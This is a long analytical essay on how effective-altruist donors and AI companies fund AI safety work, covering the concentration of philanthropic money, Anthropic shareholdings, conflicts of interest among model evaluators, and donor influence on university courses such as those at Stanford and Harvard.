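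Few people make these decisions. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from just one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and one $10 million grant went from first conversation to approval in 12 days. This helps charities that need money quickly, but a researcher whose work one or two people find unconvincing may have nowhere else to seek a comparable sum. Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, who described the field as having "effectively one big funder".

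Funding should become a little less concentrated in 2026, as more money comes from within the AI industry. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that the funders it lists will give about $1.8 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to 56%. The largest new funder, at $250 million, is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose main asset is a large stake in OpenAI.

### What the AI companies spend themselves

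None of these totals includes the companies' own safety teams. *Safety Spending at Scale* gives the only recent estimate of the leading companies' internal spending, $400 million to $700 million in 2025. Its reliability is limited, because it also estimates that all philanthropic spending that year was $150 million to $250 million, and Coefficient Giving alone spent more than that. If the estimate for the companies is about right, adding it to the bulletin's $554 million puts the EA share of the combined total at 43% to 57%. Including government spending would lower that share by a few percentage points.

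The company estimate is at least believable on a rough check. Olson (March 2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at these companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Assuming 300 people, the estimate comes to $1.3 million to $2.3 million per person, which is high but possible once the total includes computing as well as salaries.

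It is less clear how much of this is safety research in the sense that EA donors mean. The estimate includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. It began as alignment research, but every company selling a chatbot now needs something like it to make the product usable. If the estimate excluded it, the companies' share would be smaller and the donors' share larger.

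The totals are also narrow in scope. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an earlier attempt to add up the money, counts only work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out concerns such as effects on the labour market. Most later totals do much the same. They therefore show who pays for one part of the response to AI, and none would include funding for a university lab studying biased hiring software.

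### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 Open Philanthropy briefly had a rival in the Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried's foundation launched that February to support work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By August the fund had committed roughly $160 million across all causes, including $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety, of which $6.6 million went to Redwood. An estimate with a wider scope puts its AI safety funding at about $32 million.

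In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but the exchange could not repay them because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use the money. FTX went bankrupt within days. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and warned that they would probably be unable to pay many of the grants they had promised. Some charities had to return money they had already received, because a bankruptcy court can reclaim gifts made with creditors' money. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

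The Future Fund's named grants make up only 2% of the dataset's total, too small a share to give it control of the field. Its collapse did harm mostly because organisations had hired staff and researchers had left jobs, relying on promises from a donor that seemed likely to give far more. The collapse also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### From grants to shares

EA money first reached a leading AI company as a donation in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. The grant made up more than two-thirds of the $43 million Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell, but Open Philanthropy got a board seat, which Karnofsky held until 2021. The grant was also nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI's nonprofit eventually received in donations.

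Open Philanthropy hoped that the seat would give it some influence over safety at a company that might build AGI. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to his sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties was better than hiding them, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest. It is hard to imagine a public agency awarding a grant of that size on the same terms.

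Several AI safety donors became shareholders in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he also became an observer on its board. Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested in that round. The center, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, plans to give $100 million to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, about $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's businesses.

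Gebru wrote in 2022 that most of Anthropic's early money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. This is correct, since Bankman-Fried alone supplied 71% of the $704 million raised in the two early rounds. It is fair to call his share effective altruist money because an effective altruist chose the investment, but much of the cash probably belonged to FTX's customers. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to repay creditors, including those customers, so the stake no longer funds AI safety.

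Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic might still tie him to the company. He and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes him as saying that they bring "no personal benefit". Forbes valued the shares at about $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that they amount to at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake was worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and would have been worth $12 billion at its valuation of $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading that November.

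### Karnofsky and the founders' pledge

Karnofsky's career connects the largest safety funder to Anthropic more directly than any investment. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. Public listings of Coefficient Giving's board still include him. He led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. The new version, from February 2026, recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and some of the likeliest reviewers belong to the field that Coefficient Giving funds.

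*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has affected any grant. It adds that nothing exists to prevent such influence, but it doesn't describe the board's rules on conflicts of interest. Board members can recuse themselves from decisions about particular grants. It would help if Coefficient Giving published which decisions Karnofsky takes no part in, because outsiders currently have to trust that he stays out of them.

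He is one of several links. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving that November from Open Philanthropy to a job shaping the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. Ajeya Cotra, another of Open Philanthropy's long-serving AI researchers, left at about the same time and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

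Anthropic's wealth could soon far exceed that of its early backers. In January its seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes, which Fortune (2026) reported as about $3.7 billion each. The total pledge was then worth about $21 billion. By March Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, and WFTV reports that it was worth $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches those gifts.

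Much of this money may never reach AI safety. The founders have named no recipients for most of it, and nothing obliges them to honour their pledge. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Effective altruists often give to malaria charities or animal welfare instead, and one co-founder plans to donate to a government savings scheme for American children. But even a small fraction going to AI safety would greatly increase its funding. The funders in the bulletin expect to give AI safety a total of about $1.8 billion this year. If the founders gave it a little over 1% of their pledge each year, they would supply 40% of the combined total.

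### Does the money go round in a loop?

The best-known version of the loop argument is a post on X by the writer Bass (2026), which drew nearly 5 million views. He argues that Anthropic has built a "regulatory capture machine", meaning one that bends rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. In his account, Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares and funds both METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He says Tarbell's journalists alarm the public about AI, which makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and creates demand for evaluators such as METR. As Anthropic's value rises, he argues, the foundation has more to give to METR and Tarbell.

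This is partly true. A foundation created by a major safety donor does hold Anthropic shares, and their value has risen enormously. Bass says the shares make up most of Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio, and that may be right. The top estimate in September, $7.7 billion, is about three-quarters of the $10.1 billion in assets on the foundation's latest tax filing. But outsiders can't confirm it, because 0.8% is only an upper limit on the stake, Forbes did not name the nonprofit that holds it, and the filing does not mention Anthropic by name. Either way, Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and Good Ventures was paying for AI safety research years before Anthropic existed.

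The next link, from Moskovitz's foundation to METR, is weaker. METR grew out of a team that received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and it then sought other donors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that some of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, but it also names the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Packard's money comes from computers and Pew's from oil, and both fortunes long predate today's AI companies. METR would lose some of its support if Anthropic failed, but Bass's claim that it is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false.

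METR's outside donors are a little less independent than they look. They include Schmidt Sciences, which has no particular link to effective altruism, but Eric Schmidt was among Anthropic's first investors. Sorting funders into "EA" and "not EA" can therefore miss what matters most for an evaluator's independence, which is whether a funder gains when the company being evaluated does.

Bass's argument also depends on the money making evaluators kinder to Anthropic, and there is little evidence that it does. The best test case so far is SaferAI, which scores twelve companies on their safety practices and gets most of its money from Tallinn. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, as we would expect if the loop argument were right. But SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent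 of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may rank first because it is the best of a poor group, and nobody has compared SaferAI's scores with those of an evaluator whose donors own no AI shares.

The last step in the argument, that alarm about AI makes Anthropic more valuable, is the hardest to believe. Coefficient Giving supplied most of Tarbell's money as of 2025, but its public records show only two direct grants, totaling $3.7 million. That is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, and investors can see that revenue and the company's technical progress for themselves. Frightening coverage can also put investors off. WFTV cites warnings about risks to humanity as one reason to doubt that Anthropic's wealth will last long enough for its staff to give it away. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which in March ran one of the earliest detailed reports on the conflicts that Anthropic money could create.

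Effective altruists have a more careful version of the argument, which doesn't require anyone to plan the outcome. An essay that circulated among them in March 2026 describes donors who sincerely prefer research they find sensible, which tends to be compatible with the company that made them rich. Groups whose work helps Anthropic look responsible would therefore grow, while those that want to stop the company would stay small. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her organisation money for that reason.

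Tallinn's case counts against this version of the charge. He led Anthropic's first big funding round, yet he wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, and his fund's priorities include efforts to restrict it. An investor's financial interest does not always decide what he funds. But Tallinn is unusual, and thousands of newly rich employees may not share his willingness to fund people who would make their shares worth less. The essay's test is whether money from Anthropic shares supplies more than 40% of safety nonprofits' funding within five years. The amount the founders have pledged suggests that it easily could.

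### What the evaluators refuse

Some organisations have rules against taking company money. METR turns down payment from the companies it assesses, and its rules on individual donors have become stricter. Its founder, Barnes, once said that it was open to gifts from ordinary AI company employees if those gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now rules out gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies, according to its donation page. Those employees may soon be the richest source of donations in the field, but METR still raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

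Some other groups are less strict about industry money. Transformer found that Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI models, accepts money from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from AI company staff when Transformer asked in March. By contrast, Tarbell refuses corporate money from AI developers and personal gifts from their employees.

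Even the strict rules cover donors who work for AI companies but not donors who only own shares in them. A ban on gifts from Anthropic's employees, for example, does not cover a foundation that owns Anthropic stock, or an investor who has never worked there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. An evaluator could meet that standard while getting most of its budget from foundations that own Anthropic shares. A better rule would require each evaluator to publish the percentage of its income that comes from donors with a stake in the company under review, and would cap that percentage.

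Evaluators need access to AI companies' systems as well as money. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's, and METR will publish its findings. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw that access at any time and that METR has too few staff to do the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared office that hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

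Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends this complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He finds that the same people sit on several of the organisations' boards and that, with a few exceptions, the same EA donors fund the organisations. One chief executive had worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. These overlaps arise partly because few people know how to test the most capable models, and most of those who do learned at an AI company or on an EA grant.

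Anthropic has begun to look for evaluators outside that circle. One of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm with no roots in effective altruism. But Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

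## How does the money reach university teaching?

EA donors have paid for student clubs, fellowships, conferences and, on a smaller scale, university courses. Stanford is the best-documented example, because The Washington Post investigated it in July 2023 and the main donor has listed its grants publicly.

### Stanford's class on human extinction

In 2018 Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped develop a class for first-year students on preventing human extinction. He taught it with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine and infectious disease. The class covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about AI in surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more concerned that AI might become as clever as people and destroy them.

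The two men were already teaching the class when Stanford received the first grant, $250,000 in December 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative opened in May 2020. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy gave it $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. Open Philanthropy later added $630,000, which brought its total to about $2.4 million. Two other funders close to the movement, Tallinn's fund and Effective Altruism Funds, gave $125,000 and $60,000 respectively, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

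The initiative also sponsored a student group, Stanford AI Alignment, which Gabriel Mukobi, then an undergraduate, announced in the summer of 2022. The group would recruit widely and "funnel" the most promising students towards careers in the field. Mukobi wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because some people considered the field disreputable. By "unaligned" he seems to have meant professors who did not share the field's concerns.

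That autumn the group ran a student-led seminar on AI safety for course credit. Mukobi advertised it in an email, offering free bubble tea and warning of human extinction, but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. By mid-2023 about 100 students had completed the group's discussion programmes.

The plan to avoid certain professors is the most troubling detail in the Post's article. Students taking a seminar for credit should be able to expect that an expert has looked for faults in the material, and a group that avoids sceptical experts will hear fewer objections. But a student came up with the plan, and the Post does not report that any donor asked for it. A new club with an unusual cause might avoid professors simply because it expects them to laugh at it.

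Luby and Edwards disagreed about the danger. Luby seemed to find the arguments persuasive, and he had reordered his lessons to help students see imminent risks from AI. He said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat. When the Post asked whether AI could take over all the computers necessary to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", saying too many people would be involved for another 20 or 30 years. But because of ChatGPT, he had come to think there should be room to think about AI safety.

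Edwards said this to a national newspaper after Open Philanthropy had given his programme at least $1.75 million, so if the donor was trying to buy his agreement, it failed. Luby's sympathy is not much evidence that the donor bought his, since the new AI models of 2023 also alarmed many people who had no grants.

The longest-lasting result of the Stanford money may be a computer science course. Edwards told the Post that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment as "a regular Stanford class", almost certainly CS120, Introduction to AI Safety. Its creator, Max Lamparth, was a fellow of the initiative and two other Stanford centres, and Luby and Edwards were among his advisers, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*. EA money therefore probably helped to support him.

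The resulting course looks little like what Gebru feared. The autumn 2025 schedule (Stanford, 2025) covers fairness, mental health and the limits of training data, and includes a lecture titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". Guests included Deb Raji of Berkeley, known for exposing bias in commercial facial recognition. Lamparth and his colleagues also warn students that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk and longtermism, and say they chose readings from a broader range of scholars.

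### Clubs, reading groups and summer research

By mid-2023, there were AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. Open Philanthropy's university fellowship paid many of their leaders. Each year, an undergraduate organiser could receive up to $80,000, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses. Few student jobs pay close to $80,000, so an organiser who came to doubt the cause would have a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

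Donor-funded organisations also offered clubs a curriculum, AI Safety Fundamentals, which an OpenAI employee had developed. With it, student organisers don't have to write a syllabus, but students at many universities meet the same arguments in the same order. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs similar courses in alignment and governance for people outside universities.

Members of reading groups discussed new alignment papers and compared their estimates of the chance that AI would end badly, which they call "P(doom)". They often got free copies of *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk. Open Philanthropy set aside up to $24,000 to give the book to attendees of a conference at Stanford. The Stanford group also gave away Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but stopped in 2023 after a decades-old racist message by Bostrom came to light.

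Students who wanted to do research could apply to MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which pairs participants with experienced researchers. The Stanford initiative started it as a trial. Zhang, one of the organisers, wrote that the aim was to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. A student with a club, a shared curriculum and a mentor could enter the field without taking a course from a professor who doubted its premises.

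### Grants for writing a course

Open Philanthropy also paid academics to develop courses on alignment, the long-run effects of AI, pandemics, other global catastrophes, effective altruism and longtermism. It said it would be excited to fund critical approaches. Grantees could depart from their outlines as long as they kept to the topic, and afterwards they had to send the syllabus, enrolment figures and student evaluations. The programme has since closed.

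The grants were small. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois $58,141 for "Computation and Humanity's Future", a course on alignment and other topics in computer science and philosophy. The University of Utah received $31,773 in August 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Southern California $33,000 for a course on debates about longtermism, and Good Ventures lists a $16,500 grant for a course on the philosophy of AI at the University of Washington.

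These four grants total about $139,000, less than the maximum yearly cost of one student organiser and one club. Open Philanthropy names 17 grantees or teams. If their grants averaged about the same as these four, the whole programme cost roughly $600,000, a quarter of what Stanford's initiative received. Judging by their titles and descriptions, only five of the 17 projects were mainly about AI. Most of the others dealt with longtermism, effective altruism or ethics. A programme of that size could have helped a few professors, but it is unlikely to have steered the teaching of AI as a whole.

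### Harvard's course and the AI companies

At Harvard, an AI company was more closely connected to the classroom than any donor described so far. In autumn 2025 Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, taught a graduate course on AI safety called CS 2881r. Barak disclosed the potential conflict of interest in his notes for students, *CS 2881R* (2025), and invited anyone troubled by it to contact him, the other staff or the university. He added that he would consider the course a success if its graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

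The course website and a list that Barak posted in September together name 11 guest speakers. Eight worked for AI developers (four for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind), and three came from the safety groups Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. None is listed as working for a university. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak explained that he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knew more about who there would be a good fit. He wrote that he was trying to include other perspectives but was not yet sure how well he was handling the conflict.

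Some of the readings also come from AI companies or from writers linked to EA. For the week on how companies train language models, all five required papers came from AI developers: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such papers are hard to avoid because the companies invented many of the methods. The following month, students read about AI systems that build better AI systems, and MacAskill had co-written one of the four required texts. Another week's list includes a report on deceptive AI that Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. EA-funded research can therefore reach a syllabus without any grant to the university, because instructors choose from existing research.

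In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 23 of the 35 students who gave an overall rating called the course excellent. One student, however, complained that it "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", left too little time to question the speakers, and discouraged controversial discussion by putting nearly every class on YouTube. Few others seem to have felt discouraged, since 27 of 29 respondents said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But students who accept what a speaker tells them have no controversial view to suppress, so their answers do not show that the course was balanced.

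The course may also have influenced careers. Of the 32 students who answered a question about their future studies or jobs, 18 said it had affected their plans "quite a bit" or "very much so". The students had been keen enough to complete a programming assignment over the summer to get a place, so the course would probably have affected a typical student less. One student, who helped to run Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, had chosen the course partly because Barak is "an industry expert in AI safety", according to an introduction by three of the students, Jay, Natalia and Atticus.

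Companies influenced this course more directly than donors usually do. A donor who gives $30,000 for a new class gets to read the syllabus at the end, while an instructor with a job at OpenAI chooses the topics and readings, invites colleagues, and answers students' questions every week. This influence doesn't depend on OpenAI asking Barak for anything, and there is no sign that it did. One student thanked Barak for providing OpenAI credits, which pay for use of the company's models, but he also encouraged the class to use models from other companies.

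Harvard's course doesn't show that companies have taken over AI safety teaching elsewhere. At Stanford, speakers from AI developers led only two of the 18 regular sessions in autumn 2025. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, a seminar on safety and alignment, students earn 35% of their grade by debating papers, and the topics include accountability and governance. In *Computer Science 690S* at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Niekum (2026) treats alignment as the fairly ordinary machine-learning problem of learning what people want from their demonstrations, preferences and feedback.

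### What different courses leave out

A wider survey, *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), finds much common ground among AI safety courses. It reviews public syllabuses from universities such as Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, along with BlueDot Impact's programmes. The university courses typically explain how AI models work, introduce safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then have students test systems or analyse their failures. The sample is illustrative rather than exhaustive. The survey compares the courses' level, orientation, teaching format and technical practice but not their funding, so it can't show whether donors caused the similarities.

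Japanese courses tend to put ethics first. The University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice" covers hiring, law enforcement and health care. Tan and colleagues wanted more practice in evaluating risks, so they designed a seven-week course at a Japanese science and engineering university. It included a guest talk on "agent foundations" and "corrigibility", the study of what makes an AI system accept correction. These ideas came largely from Yudkowsky's circle and have spread well beyond the American clubs that EA donors funded.

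The table compares the 2023 alignment version of AI Safety Fundamentals with two university courses. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes the first, a 2023 undergraduate philosophy course whose instructor wanted an introduction that did not just copy AI Safety Fundamentals. The second is Barak's course at Harvard.

| Topic | AI Safety Fundamentals | Philosophy course | Harvard CS 2881r |
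|---|---|---|---|
| AI that learns the wrong goals | Main subject | Two weeks | One week |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Covered in depth | No week of its own | One week |
| Jailbreaks and security | Touched on | No week of its own | One week |
| Consciousness | Not covered | One week | Not covered |
| Duties to future people | Not covered | One week | Not covered |
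| Jobs and the economy | Not covered | Part of one reading | One week |
| War and surveillance | Not covered | Part of one reading | One week |
| Discrimination | Not covered | No week of its own | No week of its own |

AI Safety Fundamentals is the narrowest of the three, as expected for a course meant to prepare people for alignment research. It teaches students how a powerful system might pursue the wrong goal and how its makers might notice, but it doesn't cover what happens if the system does exactly what an employer or an army wants.

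The philosophy course covers questions that engineers tend to skip, such as whether a language model could be conscious and who is responsible for the risks of a new technology, but it has much less on how to test or secure a real model. It is also not fully independent of effective altruism. The three required readings for the week on duties to future people are by MacAskill, Bostrom and Carlsmith, who have each worked within the movement or close to it, so a student could finish that week without reading a serious opponent of longtermism.

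Harvard's course covers more present-day problems than either of the others, including people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak also listed individual freedom and mass surveillance among the questions he might cover. But the course has no week on discrimination, even though a biased hiring program is among the most familiar examples of AI doing harm. The courses at Stanford and Tokyo do include the subject.

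Harvard students can learn about discrimination in courses on ethics or law, so its omission from Barak's course does not necessarily mean that anyone there considers it unimportant. EA grants do not easily explain the omission either. Barak discloses a job at OpenAI and no grant from an EA donor, yet his course has the same gap as the curriculum that EA-funded clubs use. A simpler explanation is that people who work on alignment tend to teach it, whoever pays them.

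### The Harvard Salient's accusations

In November 2026 The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, accused EA organisations of turning Harvard into an "ideological conversion institute". According to the article, they pay recent graduates to attend classes, pose as students, recruit undergraduates and help friendly professors add EA content to popular courses. It also alleges that the organisations offer jobs and contacts only to students who are completely loyal to effective altruism.

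The evidence for the claim about classes comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism's own recruitment material. In the passages the magazine quotes, the centre wanted campus organisers who could build rapport with 18-year-olds and find professors "friendly to EA". If the quotations are accurate, the centre did hope to influence teaching, but a job listing can't show whether it succeeded. The quoted passages also contain no instruction to pose as an undergraduate.

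The magazine put its claims to the two presidents of the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), which supports Harvard's EA student group. Sarah Bluhm said that NEST only gives advice and resources, that student leaders choose their own officers and programming, and that no NEST role includes attending classes. Matt Reardon described a more active job, in which staff arrange speakers, organise food for social events and meet students individually. He was not opposed to staff attending classes where they were welcome.

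The Salient calls these answers double-speak. They differ in emphasis but are compatible, because a student committee can choose a speaker and leave the arrangements to a paid organiser. Members still deserve to know who employs the person buying their dinner, and Reardon's answer shows that NEST offers more than advice.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the student group's faculty advisers, said that the group does not consult him on its decisions and that he did not know of its links to NEST or of any ideological test for its fellowships. He said he would step down if he thought the group cared more about "AI doomerism" than about effective philanthropy. An adviser with so little involvement can't vouch for how the group treats its members, but a group that demanded complete loyalty would be unlikely to keep an adviser who says such things. The group's student leaders did not respond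 to the magazine.

The article wrongly describes effective altruists as usually giving to charities that try to prevent unlikely, world-ending events. People who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge give far more to global health. The article's claim about paid organisers is better supported, since the Stanford case shows that EA donors have spent heavily on student groups. But the clearest example of AI safety entering Harvard's curriculum is the course created by Barak, a professor who also has a job at OpenAI.

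In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded to the wider criticism of that autumn. He said that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them and that it could explain itself better. That is a fair answer to people who call effective altruism a cult, but it does not help a student who wants to know whether a classmate is a paid recruiter. The centre could settle that question by publishing its organisers' names and duties.

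### Does paying for a course change it?

Utah is one of the few places where a course can be compared before and after a grant. Daniel Brown was already teaching human-AI alignment there in autumn 2022, and Open Philanthropy's award is dated 2023. The description in Brown's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (2022) begins with the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, then moves on to active learning, human preferences and algorithmic teaching. The description in Brown's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (2023), from the first autumn after the award, opens in the same words. The readings could have changed more than the description, but the grant does not seem to have changed the course fundamentally.

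The Washington course also fits poorly with the idea that donors pay only for warnings of catastrophe. In *Philosophy of AI*, Moore (2022) told students they would ask what it means to think and how computers differ from people, and would survey the history of artificial intelligence and related fields such as neuroscience.

A donor can still influence teaching without asking for changes to any course. If it funds a course on longtermism instead of one on algorithmic discrimination, one professor gets time to prepare and the other does that work unpaid. Professors who want the money may also choose a topic they expect the donor to like. Comparing the same course before and after a grant would not reveal either effect.

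As with research grants, the applicants the funder turned down would make a better test. If most of them taught their courses anyway, the grants made little difference to what universities offered. If they dropped the courses or rewrote them to suit another funder, the critics would have a much stronger case. The funder knows who applied and has collected its grantees' syllabuses, so it could make much of this comparison itself. There is good evidence that EA money built clubs and paid organisers, but so far none that it changed what a professor taught.

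## Does the money decide what gets researched?

EA donors have made AI safety research much bigger, but there is little evidence that they changed what individual researchers study. Research should be easier to influence than teaching, because a professor can teach a course without a grant, while a researcher outside a company usually needs someone to pay for a salary and computing. The most direct account of an institution shaping safety research to suit itself concerns the AI company OpenAI and its own staff.

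### How a field comes to share its ideas

In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began tracing where the ideas behind AI safety came from and how they were spreading. As *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed 2023) explains, they read the founding texts on existential risk, identified the research, fellowships, community projects and institutions that donors were funding, and described what the money produced. The journal First Monday published the study in 2024.

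The Princeton group concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into an epistemic community, a network of people who share values, methods and standards for what counts as knowledge. They saw the community's culture forming in four places, including online and in forecasting. Online, someone who has just read *Superintelligence* can discuss it on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, then get career advice from 80,000 Hours. In forecasting, professionals predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. If a model reaches that score earlier than predicted, some people in the field conclude that AI is advancing faster than the efforts to make it safe, and that safety research needs more money.

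The third place is research papers, which cover alignment, unexpected abilities in larger models, resistance to rare disasters, and "systemic safety", a category that includes privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias. The last is prize competitions, which offer up to $1 million for solving technical problems or writing papers. Organisers increasingly attached these contests to academic computer science conferences to bring AI safety into the mainstream.

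Ahmed heard Sam Bowman, a New York University computer scientist on leave at Anthropic, point out that most AI safety advocates came from these communities but a growing number of newcomers did not. Ahmed argues that the newcomers still pass through institutions that older members shaped. A student who has never heard of longtermism may learn from a curriculum, apply for a fellowship and publish on a forum that longtermists built.

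This is a believable account of how ideas can spread without anyone giving orders, but it can't show how much of the spread was due to money. The group started with what donors were funding, so they were bound to find research that donors liked. They would also have had to study researchers who never received donor money to learn what the money changed.

Ahmed's main worry is that the field could become an "epistemic monoculture" in which one set of ideas crowds out the rest. Ahmed raises this as a question, and some later evidence suggests that it hasn't happened, at least so far. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more opposed such views than the interviewers had expected. The sample is small, though, and experts who disagree about how a catastrophe would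 happen may still all agree that catastrophe is the thing to study.

The First Monday study appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors as saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish in mainstream venues. If so, EA donors are only some of the people imposing those limits.

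### Prizes for writing about extinction

Gebru's example of donors steering research was a 2022 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The FTX Future Fund sponsored the workshop, and the organisers offered $100,000 in prizes for papers, more than Gebru had seen in any academic discipline.

According to the organisers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, half of the money was for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Their explanations had to engage with existing arguments for the risk or with strategies for reducing it. As far as the organisers knew, theirs was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise the subject.

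A researcher who had spent a year making image-recognition software harder to fool could have competed for the second $50,000 by adding a few pages on why the same weakness might matter in a far more capable system. The experiments would have been the same. The prize might still have influenced the researcher, who would have had to read the arguments to write those pages and might have found them convincing. But because a paper can mention extinction without any change to its experiments, counting such papers is a poor way to measure how far donors have changed the research itself.

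An author who thought extinction had nothing to do with their work would have struggled to win that half of the money, though the rules did not require authors to agree that AI might kill everyone.

The same donor also ran a contest that sceptics could win. The Future Fund published an estimate that, if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential by losing control of the technology. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million to anyone whose analysis moved it below 3% or above 75%.

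The fund offered a large sum for proof that it was worrying too much, which suggests that it wanted more than agreement. But it also chose the questions, which were about when AGI would arrive and whether people would lose control of it. A scholar who thought that biased hiring software deserved the money more could have won nothing even if they were right.

### Steering or selection

Donors can end up with a field of like-minded researchers in two ways. Researchers can change topics to get the money, or donors can fund people who already think as they do. Gebru's claim that research follows the funding fits either explanation.

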